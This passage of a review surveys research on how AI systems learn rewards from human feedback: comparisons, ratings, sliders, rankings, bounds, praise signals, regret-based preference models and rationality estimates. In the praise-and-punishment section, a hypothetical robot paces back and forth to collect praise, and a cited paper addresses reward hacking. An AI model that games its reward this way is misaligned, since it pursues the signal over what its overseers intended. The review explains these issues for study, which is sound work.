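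Thirty of the 31 participants accepted at least one route that departed from their original rules, and participants chose the alternative in 44% of comparisons. Under the original rules, the robot's routes took on average 1.81 times as long as they would have without rules. After the comparisons, the ratio fell about 14%, to 1.55.

These choices suggest that many people hadn't foreseen the drawbacks of their rules. Participants expressed their own preferences, although 24 of the 31 belonged to an engineering faculty and six had some background in robot motion or urban planning. The 21 newcomers drew rules with more varied effects than the ten people who had used the system before, and the newcomers' routes improved more.

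The faster routes are weaker evidence that the revised rules matched what people wanted, because the software started from the strictest reading of the rules and could only relax them. Accepting alternatives was therefore likely to save time. The robot also became somewhat less predictable. At every stage, participants' average rating of how well they had specified its behaviour was between 7.5 and 7.9 out of 10, so they didn't feel the comparisons had made much difference.

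Some participants complained that they had to choose between two bad options, and almost half wanted to edit their rules during the comparisons. Others rejected a route because it broke both an important rule and a minor one. They would have accepted a route that broke only the minor rule, but had no way to tell the software.

### Saying which feature matters

One solution is to ask for the reason as well. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, follow each comparison with a second question, about which feature was most responsible for the choice. If a person picks a car that stays further from other traffic and closer to the centre of its lane, the choice alone doesn't reveal which of these they care about. The software assumes that people are more likely to name a feature if it matters to them and differs a lot between the clips:

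P(feature f) ∝ exp(β × w_f × |difference in feature f|)

w_f is the weight of the feature, and β measures how reliably the person identifies the right feature. The software combines this with the answer to the comparison to update its estimate of the weights.

Ten students with at least a year of driving experience taught a simulated car their own preferences. They answered 20 ordinary comparisons and 20 that included the question about features, then watched the resulting cars drive in ten new situations. In 74% of cases, they chose the car that had learned from the extra question. This test is more realistic than matching an assigned reward because people judged new behaviour by their own standards, but it is very small. It also favoured the feature questions, since participants gave up to 40 answers with them and only 20 without.

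The extra question may also have improved the comparisons. In a small pilot study, Basu and colleagues estimated how consistently participants chose the better clip. Their estimates imply that, for clips one point apart, people would choose correctly about 83% of the time with ordinary comparisons and more than 99% with feature questions. This may be because the software chose clips that differed in only a few features, which made them easier to compare.

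Participants could skip a feature question if they were unsure, and this helped in simulations. Surprisingly, the software learned less well when it accounted for possible skips when choosing questions. The method also requires features that people can understand, which rules out most rewards that a neural network learns from raw observations.

Merker and colleagues do the reverse in *Asking Smarter Questions*, where the robot tells the person which feature to look at. Their robot begins with demonstrations, an approach they take from *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), and then uses comparisons to learn what the demonstrations leave unclear. If a person neglects a feature while demonstrating, as in the earlier example of the knife, the robot may draw false conclusions about that feature. Ordinary methods then use their first questions to correct the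 error.

The new method first sorts the features into three groups. It keeps what was inferred from the demonstrations about features the person handled consistently, discards what was inferred about neglected features, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. This leaves the most uncertainty about the neglected features, so choosing questions by information gain leads to questions about them. In simulations, the method raised the reward of the robot's best trajectories by 13.0% on average after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with the usual starting estimate.

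In the user study, 12 people each tried all four combinations of having or not having this informed starting estimate and the explanations. With each combination, they answered ten questions in each of two tasks. The simulated demonstrations had neglected the distance to a laptop in one task and the distance to a person in the other. When explanations were included, participants were told which feature had been neglected and asked to focus on it.

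The researchers assigned four objectives: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from both the laptop and the person. They measured how well the robot's best trajectories scored on the assigned reward after ten questions. The informed estimate and the explanations each improved this score significantly, by similar amounts, and using both improved it by more than the sum of the two separate gains. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced workload from about 25 to 17 out of 100. But when participants ranked the four versions, they showed no significant preference for those with explanations.

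The study tested both ideas under favourable conditions. The software was always given the feature that the demonstrations had neglected, whereas in practice it would have to infer it and could get it wrong. Participants also gave no demonstrations, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work with the gaps that real people leave in theirs.

Explanations helped real people more than the simulations predicted. In the simulations, adding explanations to the usual starting estimate eventually produced worse rewards than leaving them out. A simulated person considers every feature equally well without an explanation but only one feature with it, so the robot learns nothing more about how to balance that feature against the others. Real people can't attend to everything at once, which may be why the explanations helped them.

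The assigned goals probably increased the benefit. Participants knew that the robot should stay away from the laptop, so when the explanation named distance from the laptop as the feature to focus on, they could pick the clip in which the robot stayed further away. But one participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance the features without guidance.

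## Ratings, sliders, rankings and other ways of answering

A choice between two clips doesn't show how much better one of them is, or whether either is any good. Other interfaces let people say more by grading each clip, moving a slider, ranking several clips, comparing whole groups, setting limits, or praising and scolding the agent while it learns. People answered faster in some of these formats, and slider answers helped software predict their next answers. But when researchers trained agents or planned robot paths from people's answers, none of these formats showed a statistically significant improvement over ordinary comparisons.

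### Grading one clip at a time

In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, a person watches a single clip of one or two seconds and gives it a grade, such as "bad" or "good". Software turns the grades into a reward in three steps:

1. It adds up the predicted reward in each clip and rescales the totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
2. It sets boundaries between the grades so that each grade covers as many clips as the person put in it. If someone calls 60 of 100 clips bad, the boundary falls between the 60th and 61st lowest totals.
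3. It adjusts the reward to make the person's grades as probable as possible.

With two grades, the assumed probability that a person calls a clip good simplifies to

P(good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(R − B)))

R is the clip's rescaled total, B is the boundary, and k is higher for people who grade more consistently. If B is 0.5 and k is 10, a clip with an R of 0.7 has an 88% chance of being graded "good", and a clip with an R of 0.55 has a 62% chance.

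Grades can show that two clips are both bad, which a choice between them cannot. If someone spreads 100 clips evenly over five grades, those grades also order 4,000 of the 4,950 possible pairs. The clips in each of the other 950 pairs share a grade, so their grades don't show which is better. More grades would separate more pairs, but people may struggle to use them consistently. When one of the researchers graded clips of a simulated running robot, agents learned better with three to seven grades than with two or eight.

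The main user study allowed only two grades. Twenty people with no experience of the tasks each taught one of three simulated robots, spending 30 minutes on ratings and 30 minutes on comparisons, in random order. They averaged 14.03 ratings a minute and 8.7 comparisons a minute. A two-grade rating and a choice between two clips can each provide at most one bit of information, so the main advantage of ratings was that people gave more of them.

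Agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons in a running task, and better in a swimming task. Only seven people did each task, and the paper reports no significance test. In the third task, a backflip, the researchers thought the best one learned from ratings looked closer to what they had in mind than the best one learned from comparisons. Participants found comparisons more demanding and more discouraging, but liked the two formats equally.

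The way software interprets ratings also matters. The original method pulls all the clips in a grade towards the same total, even if the person thinks some of them are slightly better than others. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, avoid this by using only the order of the grades. Their software draws one clip from each grade, ranks the clips by predicted return, and measures how far the ranks are from the grades. Suppose three clips have grades of 1, 2 and 0, and the current reward ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The error is

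((0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²) / 3 ≈ 0.67

The measure falls to zero when the ranks match the grades. As with Soft-TAC, the software uses a smoothed version of it. People can also choose their own scale, and add a lower grade if a clip is worse than any they have seen so far.

Eight people, seven of them with a background in computing, rated clips of a simulated arm, a hopping robot or both, using between 4 and 12 grades. Kharyal and colleagues then trained rewards on the same 100 ratings per person with both the new method and the original. The hopping robot's average return was 1,410 with the new method and 724 with the original. The arm's was −27.7 with the new method and −44.6 with the original, where closer to zero is better. Both differences were statistically significant. They show that the new method makes better use of ratings, but not whether rating clips works better than comparing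 pairs, because nobody in the study compared pairs.

Participants rated the workload at 2.05 out of 7, though the first three didn't fill in the questionnaire. In tests with simulated answers, the new method was given as many ratings as three comparison-based methods were each given comparisons, and it ended with higher returns than they did on four of six tasks. A comparison uses two clips and a rating uses one, so a real person giving ratings would also have watched half as many clips.

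### Saying how much better

A slider keeps the two clips but records the strength of the preference. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, showed people two videos of a robot serving a drink. Participants moved a slider towards the video they preferred, and further if they preferred it strongly. The software treats the slider's position, from −1 to 1, as a measure of the gap in reward:

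position = (R(A) − R(B)) / c

Here c is the gap in reward at which the person pushes the slider all the way to one end. If c is 10 and the slider is at 0.3, path A is worth 3 points more than path B. A plain choice would reveal only that A is worth more. Because c isn't known in advance, the software estimates it along with the reward weights.

People place a slider less precisely than the simulations assumed. After trying the interface with a few users, the researchers assumed a typical error of 0.35, compared with 0.1 in the simulations. An error of that size can easily hide the difference between a slight preference and a moderate one.

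Two online studies, with 18 and 14 people, compared the slider with a choice between A, B and "about equal". Participants taught the robot their own preferences about which drink to bring, how fast to move, how high to lift the drink, whether to carry it over or behind a pan, and which way the pan should face. They first wrote these preferences down to help them stay consistent. They then answered ten questions in each format and rated the path the robot chose as a result.

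The software predicted people's answers to ten new questions significantly better after learning from the slider than after learning from choices. But the new questions also used the slider, which may have favoured the software that had learned from slider answers. Participants didn't rate the paths learned from the slider significantly higher. Choices led to slightly higher ratings when the software picked questions at random, and the slider did when the software picked informative ones. The robot had only 120 paths to choose from, so two somewhat different rewards could easily lead to the same path.

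People found plain choices easier than the slider and no less expressive. Wilde and colleagues think the slider is worth the extra effort because it greatly improved the predictions. It is harder to justify for someone who only wants a robot to serve drinks well, because the robot's paths were no better with the slider.

### Putting several clips in order

A ranking of six clips gives the order of 15 pairs, and has 720 possible answers instead of two. To learn from rankings, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, use the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to longer lists. It assumes that the person picks the best clip, then the best of those left, and so on. For three clips, the probability of the order A, B, C is

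exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)) + exp(R(C))) × exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(B)) + exp(R(C)))

If there are only three clips, worth 2, 1 and 0 points, the person still gives the right order only about half the time (0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.49).

Rankings can also reveal that respondents want different things. Suppose half of a group ranks three clips A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison would split evenly, as it would if people had no preference and answered at random. The rankings show the disagreement because only two of the six possible orders appear.

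Myers and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf holds fruit but is full, the top one is for cooked meals, and the bottom one has space but is for toys. People reasonably disagree about the best shelf, and one reward fitted to all their answers may satisfy nobody. Their method learns several rewards and how common each one is. It doesn't require a record of who gave which answer, so it can also help when one person wants different things at different times. But someone has to set the number of rewards in advance, and when people rank six clips at a time, the mathematical guarantee covers only two rewards.

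In one study, 24 people ranked clips of a simulated moon lander. For each ranking, on-screen instructions asked them to favour either a soft landing or staying in the air, but the software was not given that instruction. In another, 26 people worked in pairs to teach the banana robot their own preferences. In both studies, the software learned faster when it chose clips by information gain than when it chose them at random. To predict people's later rankings equally well, it needed about 35% fewer rankings for the moon lander and about 10% fewer for the banana robot.

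These studies support choosing the clips carefully, but they don't show whether rankings are better than comparisons, because no participants made ordinary comparisons. The researchers also measured only how well the software predicted people's rankings, so it isn't clear how well a robot would behave using the learned rewards.

### Comparing groups of clips

Comparing many clips at once can also get more from each answer. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a screen with two linked halves. On the left, a circular chart sorts the agent's recent behaviour into clusters of similar clips, with smaller clusters inside larger ones. The person clicks on clusters to fill two groups of videos on the right, removes any clips that don't belong, and picks the better group. Grey lines on the chart show comparisons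 the software suggests because its predictions for them are uncertain, and coloured lines show comparisons already made.

The software then converts each answer into ordinary pairs of clips, one from each group. A group of four and a group of six give 24 possible pairs, but the software records only six, chosen so that every clip appears at least once. When the researchers recorded every possible pair, agents often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

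Ten people who used reinforcement learning in their daily work taught a simulated one-legged robot to hop to the right, with 21 minutes for this interface and 21 minutes for ordinary comparisons. The researchers told them to judge clips mainly by movement to the right and to use height to break ties.

| | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences recorded | (baseline) | 86.7% more |
| Preferences that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
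| Average final reward | 648 | 1,043 |

Groups led to a better robot in seven of the ten sessions, but Kompatscher and colleagues say the sample was too small to claim statistical significance.

Groups produced more correct preferences than pairs mostly because people gave more preferences overall. For every 100 preferences people gave with pairs, about 87 were correct. In the same time, they gave about 187 with groups, and about 167 were correct. That is 91% more correct preferences, of which the lower error rate alone would have added only about 2%. But several preferences from a single decision about two groups probably teach the software less than the same number of separate decisions.

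Simulations on six tasks separate the two effects more clearly. The researchers compared pairs chosen by the software, groups chosen by the software, and groups chosen by the simulated user, then repeated the test with the same number of preferences for every method. The scores in the last column use the same scale for all six tasks.

| Method | Preferences in the original test | Final reward compared with pairs | Score with equal numbers of preferences |
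|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs chosen by software | 400 | (baseline) | 0.58 |
| Groups chosen by software | 1,209 | 41% higher | 0.00 |
| Groups chosen by the user | 690 | 69% higher | 0.92 |

When the number of preferences was equal, groups chosen by the software did significantly worse than pairs, so their earlier lead depended on having more preferences. Groups chosen by the user still did best, which suggests that letting users choose what to compare also helps, but their lead over pairs was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.078).

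The simulated user also had an unfair advantage, because it looked up the true reward of each clip and spread its comparisons evenly from the worst behaviour to the best. A real person has to find those clips by watching them. Participants in the human study rated the group interface as more efficient but harder to use. One participant, who used it to train the best robot of all, called it "more cognitively demanding".

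Some of the same researchers had already used a map of behaviours to tune reward weights in *Interactive Reward Tuning* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). Each point on the map is a behaviour that results from a particular set of weights, and similar behaviours lie close together. The person selects a cluster and sees sample videos, the weights behind them, and graphs of the robot's movements. They narrow the search until they find a behaviour they like, and its weights then define the reward.

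The paper's example is a simulated walking robot that has to do the splits. Its reward has four terms: the angle between the thighs, closeness to the ground, straight legs and a straight torso. In one cluster of behaviours, the straightness terms had too much weight, so the robot stayed rigid and fell over. In another, the thigh and ground terms had more weight, and the robot at least attempted the splits. This shows a person how the weights affect behaviour, which comparisons do not. But the software must first train an agent that can adapt to any set of weights.

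Shi and colleagues tested the idea only with simulated users, who searched for a target among 200 random points. A score of 1 meant finding the target exactly. After an average of 15 questions, users scored 0.954 with the map and 0.929 with pairwise comparisons under one model of human error. Under another, they scored 0.972 with the map and 0.904 with comparisons.

In the test, the researchers assumed that the map grouped similar behaviours perfectly. They also counted judging a whole cluster as one question, although a person might have to watch several videos to do that. They acknowledge that people who aren't used to visual analysis would need training, which could take longer than comparing pairs.

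### Setting targets and limits

Some wishes are limits rather than preferences. A doctor planning internal radiotherapy for cervical cancer may want the treatment to cover more than 95% of the tumour and refuse any plan that covers less than 90%. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* calls the 95% target a soft bound and the 90% limit a hard bound. Unlike a large penalty, a hard bound rules out any plan that violates it, however good the plan is otherwise.

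The person sees a few possible plans, adjusts one bound, and then sees a new set. The software ranks the plans by how close they are to the new bound, on the assumption that the closest ones interest the person most, and uses this ranking to update its estimate of how much each outcome matters. The assumption won't always hold, because someone who lowers the limit on radiation to the bladder may want plans far below the limit, not just under it. The software also looks for plans that slightly violate one bound but do much better elsewhere, and shows them to the person.

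The researchers tested the interface with 21 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Participants looked for a magazine cover image with an assigned balance of realism and vivid colour. By the second round, bounds had led to significantly better images than pairwise choices or full rankings, though only narrowly (p = 0.05 for both). The advantage over partial rankings, in which people order only some of the options, was not significant. Participants also scored each format from 1 to 5:

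| Format | Mental effort | Expressiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| Partial ranking | 3.00 | 3.58 |
| Pairwise choice | 2.75 | 3.20 |
| Full ranking | 2.25 | 2.58 |

Participants trusted bounds more than the other formats. The check for overlooked alternatives seems to have helped, since people who had it stopped searching sooner after a good image appeared. However, stopping sooner is a sign of confidence, which people can also have in a poor choice.

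In a second test, one expert looked for radiotherapy plans for three past patients, balancing the dose to the tumour against the doses to five healthy areas. The researchers scored each plan against the one that clinicians had approved, so a score of 1 meant an equally good plan. The expert averaged 1.11 with bounds and between 0.80 and 0.82 with the other formats. For one patient, the plan found with bounds covered slightly more of the tumour than the approved plan (96.0% against 95.6%) and gave the bladder a lower dose (436 centigrays against 458). The best plan the expert found with pairwise choices covered 89.0% of the tumour and gave the bladder 556 centigrays.

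The differences are large, but they come from one person. In both studies, people chose among finished solutions. Nobody trained an agent on the bounds, so it isn't clear how well they would work in a reward function that has to guide an agent through many steps.

### Marking the best part of a clip

When someone prefers a whole clip, the software still has to work out which moments made it better. An obvious solution is to ask the person to mark the good part, but people find this tiring. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, tested four ways of teaching with 144 people recruited online. Half of them taught a moon lander to land upright between two flags, and each tried all four methods in a different order:

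- flying the lander themselves with the keyboard
- giving a clip a thumbs up or thumbs down
- choosing the better of two clips
- dragging the two ends of a slider to mark the best part of a clip.

The other half did similar tasks with photo captions, such as typing a caption or marking the part of a photo that best justified one.

In both groups, people rated marking the best part as the hardest and most frustrating method, and it took them the longest. On the moon lander, people took longer to choose between two clips than to give a thumbs up or down, found choosing harder, and felt less confident about their answers. Ratings were also faster in the study that gave people only two grades.

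Participants didn't always prefer the easiest method. When they ranked the four methods, the moon lander group put flying the lander first, followed by choosing between clips, thumbs up or down, and marking. The caption group put thumbs up or down first and marking last.

Koppol and colleagues also tried to measure effort directly, by asking people to press a key whenever a circle turned pink. Slower reactions should mean the main task takes more attention. Yet people in the caption group reacted fastest while marking, the method they had rated as hardest. They may have had more chances to watch the circle because marking took so long.

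The study measured effort but didn't train a reward on anyone's answers. Marking may still be worthwhile if it gives the software much more information than a thumbs up does. The lander had only four controls, so the ease of flying it may not carry over to other machines. Demonstrating a task on a robot arm with many joints is much harder.

### Praise and punishment during learning

People can also react to the agent as it learns, by pressing one button for praise and another for punishment. The simplest approach is to treat each press as a reward and train the agent to maximize the total. This can fail because people use praise to mark an action as right, but the agent learns to accumulate as much praise as it can.

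Suppose someone is teaching a robot to walk to a door three steps away. They give it 1 point for each step towards the door and −0.5 for each step back. Walking straight to the door earns 3 points. Each step forwards and back earns a net 0.5 points, so after seven rounds the robot has 3.5 points and is no closer to the door. Each score is sensible on its own, but together they reward pacing back and forth. Koppol and colleagues note that people tend to give too much positive reward, which increases this risk.

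TAMER, a framework Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, treats the signals as judgements of individual actions. It learns to predict how the person would react and picks the action with the best predicted reaction, without adding up future rewards. The robot in the example would then always step forwards. According to *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, choosing actions this way may not lead to the best policy in tasks that require continuous control, such as moving a robot's joints.

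People also use praise to say what the agent should do next. In *Teachable Robots*, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal (2008) asked untrained people to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake by sending it rewards, and participants often used the rewards this way. An ordinary learning algorithm credits such a reward to whatever the robot has just done, so encouragement to pick up the flour can reinforce putting down the eggs. Thomaz and Breazeal then changed the system, for example by giving people a separate way to direct the robot's attention. In follow-up experiments with human teachers, the robot learned significantly better on several measures.

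Later work supports the view that people use these signals to communicate. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), by Mark Ho and colleagues, tested whether people teach by trying to shape behaviour through the rewards themselves or by signalling which behaviour they want. Across three sets of experiments, people strongly favoured signalling. An interface that records button presses therefore has to interpret what the person meant by them before using them as a reward.

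## What people judge when they compare two clips

Software that learns from comparisons usually assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. When researchers taught people a reward and then asked them to compare clips, the answers fit better with the assumption that people tend to prefer the clip that shows better decisions. Software that assumes the wrong rule may learn the wrong reward even from someone who answered carefully. Researchers can get people to judge clips by a different rule by training them or rewording the question, but it isn't clear that the new answers are closer to what people want.

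### Three accounts of a preference

The usual assumption is that people judge a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it, which ignores what happens before and after the clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two short clips of a fast car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In the other, the car escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it contains no penalty yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

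Their alternative is regret, which measures how far each action fell short of the best one available. Let V(s) be the return an agent can expect from state s if it acts as well as possible from then on, and let Q(s, a) be the return it can expect if it first takes action a and then acts as well as possible. Then

regret = sum over the clip of V(s) − Q(s, a)

A clip in which every action was the best available has a regret of zero.

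The third account is the change in expected return, which compares the agent's prospects at the end of the clip with those at the start:

change in expected return = partial return + V(last state) − V(first state)

All three can be used in the Bradley-Terry model, with lower regret counting as better.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle loses 1 point per move and gains 1 for collecting a coin and 50 for reaching the goal. Suppose it starts six moves from the goal, so the best possible return is 44. In clip A, it makes three moves away from the goal and collects a coin, which can't be collected again. In clip B, it makes three moves towards the goal.

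| | Clip A (coin) | Clip B (towards the goal) |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −3 |
| Best return still available afterwards | 41 | 47 |
| Regret | 5 | 0 |
| Change in expected return | −5 | 0 |

Partial return predicts that people will pick clip A 73% of the time. The other two accounts predict that they will pick clip B 99% of the time. If a person picks B, software based on partial return may infer that they dislike coins.

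Regret and the change in expected return always agree when nothing happens by chance, but they can differ when chance is involved. Suppose the vehicle is ten moves from the goal, so driving there is worth 40 points. A tunnel beside it is equally likely to come out one move from the goal or at a sheep, which loses 50 points and ends the trip. Entering the tunnel uses one move and is worth −1.5 on average, so its regret is 41.5 wherever the vehicle comes out. If it comes out near the goal, its expected return rises by 8. When that outcome is compared with driving on for one move, the tunnel is better by the change in expected return, driving on is better by regret, and the two tie at −1 on partial return.

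### Which account fits people's answers

Knox and colleagues tested partial return and regret on a similar grid with no randomness. They recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, taught them the rewards as amounts of money and let them practise driving. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most three moves long. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

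Regret predicted the answers better, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that regret typically gave the actual answer a probability of about 57%, and partial return about 54%. Both figures are low, partly because people could also call two clips equal. Among pairs with the same gap in partial return, people still tended to favour the clip that improved the vehicle's prospects more, so they were considering something that partial return leaves out.

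Knox and colleagues then learned rewards from the answers and computed the best driving under each reward. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret account led to near-optimal driving more often than partial return did. With about 180 or more, both always led to near-optimal driving, though regret's was usually slightly better. The researchers had collected a second batch of answers solely to improve partial return's results, and without that batch, partial return led to worse driving than moving at random.

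Part of the problem is that answers based on partial return can lack the information needed to find the best behaviour, however many answers people give. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. Someone who always picks the clip with the higher partial return will rank a win above the safe action and the safe action above a loss. That ranking is the same whether the win is worth 9 or 11, but the safe action is best at 9 and the risky one is best at 11. Answers based on regret differ between the two cases. Knox and colleagues proved that an unlimited number of such answers, covering every possible pair of clips, always identifies the best behaviour. Answers based on partial return can reveal the size of the win only if people are sometimes inconsistent, because how often they slip then indicates how close the two clips' partial returns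 are.

The regret model also makes a strong assumption, that people can recognise the best available action. Knox and colleagues made the best route hard to see from most positions, so their participants often couldn't have known it, and the regret model still did better. But those participants had been taught the rewards and had practised the task, whereas someone who has just bought a robot may not know what else it could have done.

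Several later methods have moved away from partial return. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) builds on the regret account, and *SP3O* (2026) proposes an account between the two, which considers what is likely to happen after the clip without making all of regret's assumptions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates people's answers using the change in expected return, arguing that partial-return answers don't match human judgements. That is strongly put, given the modest gap between 0.57 and 0.62, but many tests with simulated users do rely on partial return, which fits people's judgements less well.

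### Getting people to follow an account

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change people's answers to fit the software. They taught every participant the rewards for the driving grid, then tried three changes to the interface.

- Showing the numbers: participants saw each clip's partial return, labelled as its score, or its regret, labelled as its opportunity cost. Nobody told them to use these numbers.
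- Training: participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised on 18 pairs, 12 of them with feedback. The main questions then asked directly which path had the higher value.
- Rewording the question: "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

In one follow-up experiment, people trained on one task before answering questions about another. Another tested a reworded question in a world with tunnels. The table shows the share of answers that matched each account, assuming people make no slips. The last column compares the rewards learned from the two groups' answers, based on the researchers' reading of graphs showing how often each reward led to near-optimal driving.

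| Change | People (changed, control) | Account | Match in control group | Match with change | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers shown | 39, 42 | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Numbers shown | 43, 42 | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | 10, 10 | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | 10, 10 | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, new task | 10, 10 | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
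| Training, new task | 10, 10 | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| New question | 9, 9 | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| New question | 9, 9 | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| New question, tunnels | 10, 10 | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| New question, tunnels | 10, 10 | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

The control groups support the earlier finding. In all four experiments without tunnels, their answers matched regret more often than partial return, so the changes had less room to increase the match with regret.

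Showing people the numbers and training them each had statistically significant effects for both accounts when the task stayed the same. Rewording the question had a smaller effect, which was significant only for partial return. In the tunnel world, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to encourage people to judge by the change in expected return, but it significantly improved the fit with regret instead, by a measure based on predicted probabilities.

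Training in partial return carried over to a new task with a spaceship and different rewards, but training in regret did not. People trained in regret found it harder to focus than those trained in partial return (2.4 against 1.2 on a 7-point scale of difficulty) and felt less able to work out the quantity they had learned (4.6 against 6.0 out of 7). Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning regret and then a second task tired people out. They suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition, since the control groups came close to doing so without calculation.

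Answers that fitted an account better didn't always lead to better rewards. Training people in partial return produced worse rewards than no training, even though their answers fitted that account far better. The researchers had chosen most clips at random, and too few pairs showed one vehicle finishing early while the other kept going. Without such pairs, answers based on partial return can't show whether each extra step is good or bad. Adding 50 simulated answers about such pairs improved the results. Training in regret led to better rewards on the new task, but the answers matched regret no better than before, so it's hard to credit the improvement to the account people had learned.

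The evidence also comes from a selected group. The researchers removed 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the first rewording experiment because they misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention. In the training experiment, they removed nine of 19 people from the control group but only one of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may not have been comparable. The statistical tests also treat each answer as a separate observation, although each person gave about 50, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

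### Better measurement or different answers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people turn a hidden reward into answers, without changing the reward itself. This is reasonable because "Which path do you prefer?" is ambiguous. A person could reasonably judge either the outcome or the quality of the decision. A more specific question removes the ambiguity, much as a survey might ask for income before tax. The two kinds of answer can also complement each other. For example, people can say that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and also that buying the ticket was a bad decision.

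Training people to apply a rule is more doubtful, because they may not agree with it. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, participants averaged 6.3 out of 7 for regret but only 4.2 for partial return. Many people trained in partial return were therefore applying a rule that they often thought gave the wrong answer. Their answers were easier for the software to interpret but less sincere as statements of what they preferred.

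The experiments can't settle the issue because the researchers supplied the reward. The researchers acknowledge that showing people the numbers requires knowing the reward in advance, so they present that experiment only as a proof of concept. The training has a similar problem, because a person can calculate a clip's score only if they know how many points everything is worth, and someone who knows that could write the reward down. Without the point values, people would have to estimate the score, and nobody tested how well that works. A better test would have people teach agents their own goals with and without the training, then choose between the resulting agents without knowing which was which.

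### How much to trust each answer

Whichever account the software uses, it also needs an assumption about how often people slip. Researchers usually express this with a number β, called the rationality coefficient:

P(A over B) = exp(β × R(A)) / (exp(β × R(A)) + exp(β × R(B)))

R is the clip's value under the chosen account. A higher β means people pick the worse clip less often. When two clips differ in value by one point, people pick the better one 52% of the time if β is 0.1, 73% if it is 1 and more than 99% if it is 5.

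Many studies simply set β to 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, argue that researchers should estimate it separately for each type of feedback, because some types are harder to give. They ask people to give feedback as if they wanted a known reward, then choose the β that makes those answers most probable. If all the clips are one point apart, this gives

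β = ln(share correct / share wrong)

Someone who is right 90% of the time has a β of 2.2, and someone who is right 60% of the time has a β of about 0.4.

Setting β too high does more harm than setting it too low. Suppose a person picks a clip that is one point worse by their own standards. With β at 1, the software gives that answer a probability of 27% under the person's true reward, so that reward remains plausible. With β at 5, the probability is 0.7%, so one mistake nearly rules that reward out. If β is too low, the software learns less from each answer. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a low β when there is no good estimate of it.

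In simulations, they estimated β from 20 pieces of feedback. When the simulated people made random mistakes, the estimate gave nearly as good results as the true value. It also helped with some systematic biases, such as short-sightedness, but not with excessive optimism. Such a bias can push the answers in one direction, and a single number for random mistakes can't correct for that.

Seven people then gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five assigned rewards on a grid, with deliberately slippery controls for the demonstrations. Estimating β improved the rewards learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the software could choose which type of feedback to request, because estimating β can lead it to switch to comparisons when it might otherwise keep asking for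 demonstrations that the person can't give well.

The best type of feedback also depends on how reliable the person is. In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative from reliable people and comparisons were more informative from erratic ones, even when β was the same for both types of feedback. A demonstration is a choice among all possible routes, so an erratic person is likely to pick one that reveals little. With a comparison, the software can limit the choice to two useful options.

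This calibration relies on people being as consistent with an assigned goal as with their own. Someone still working out what they want may be much less consistent, so a β estimated from assigned goals could be too high, which is more harmful than one that is too low.

### Repeated answers and disagreement

A more direct way to measure consistency is to ask the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and then judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. If people have a stable favourite and pick it with probability p each time, the two choices agree with probability

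p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 0.68 when p is 0.8, so about one answer in five would go against the person's usual preference. Christiano and colleagues assumed an error rate of at least 5% for their robot clips and Atari games. The calculation is rough because it treats all pairs as equally hard and ignores the option to call the answers about equal. Slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on pairs for which people had called one answer "much better".

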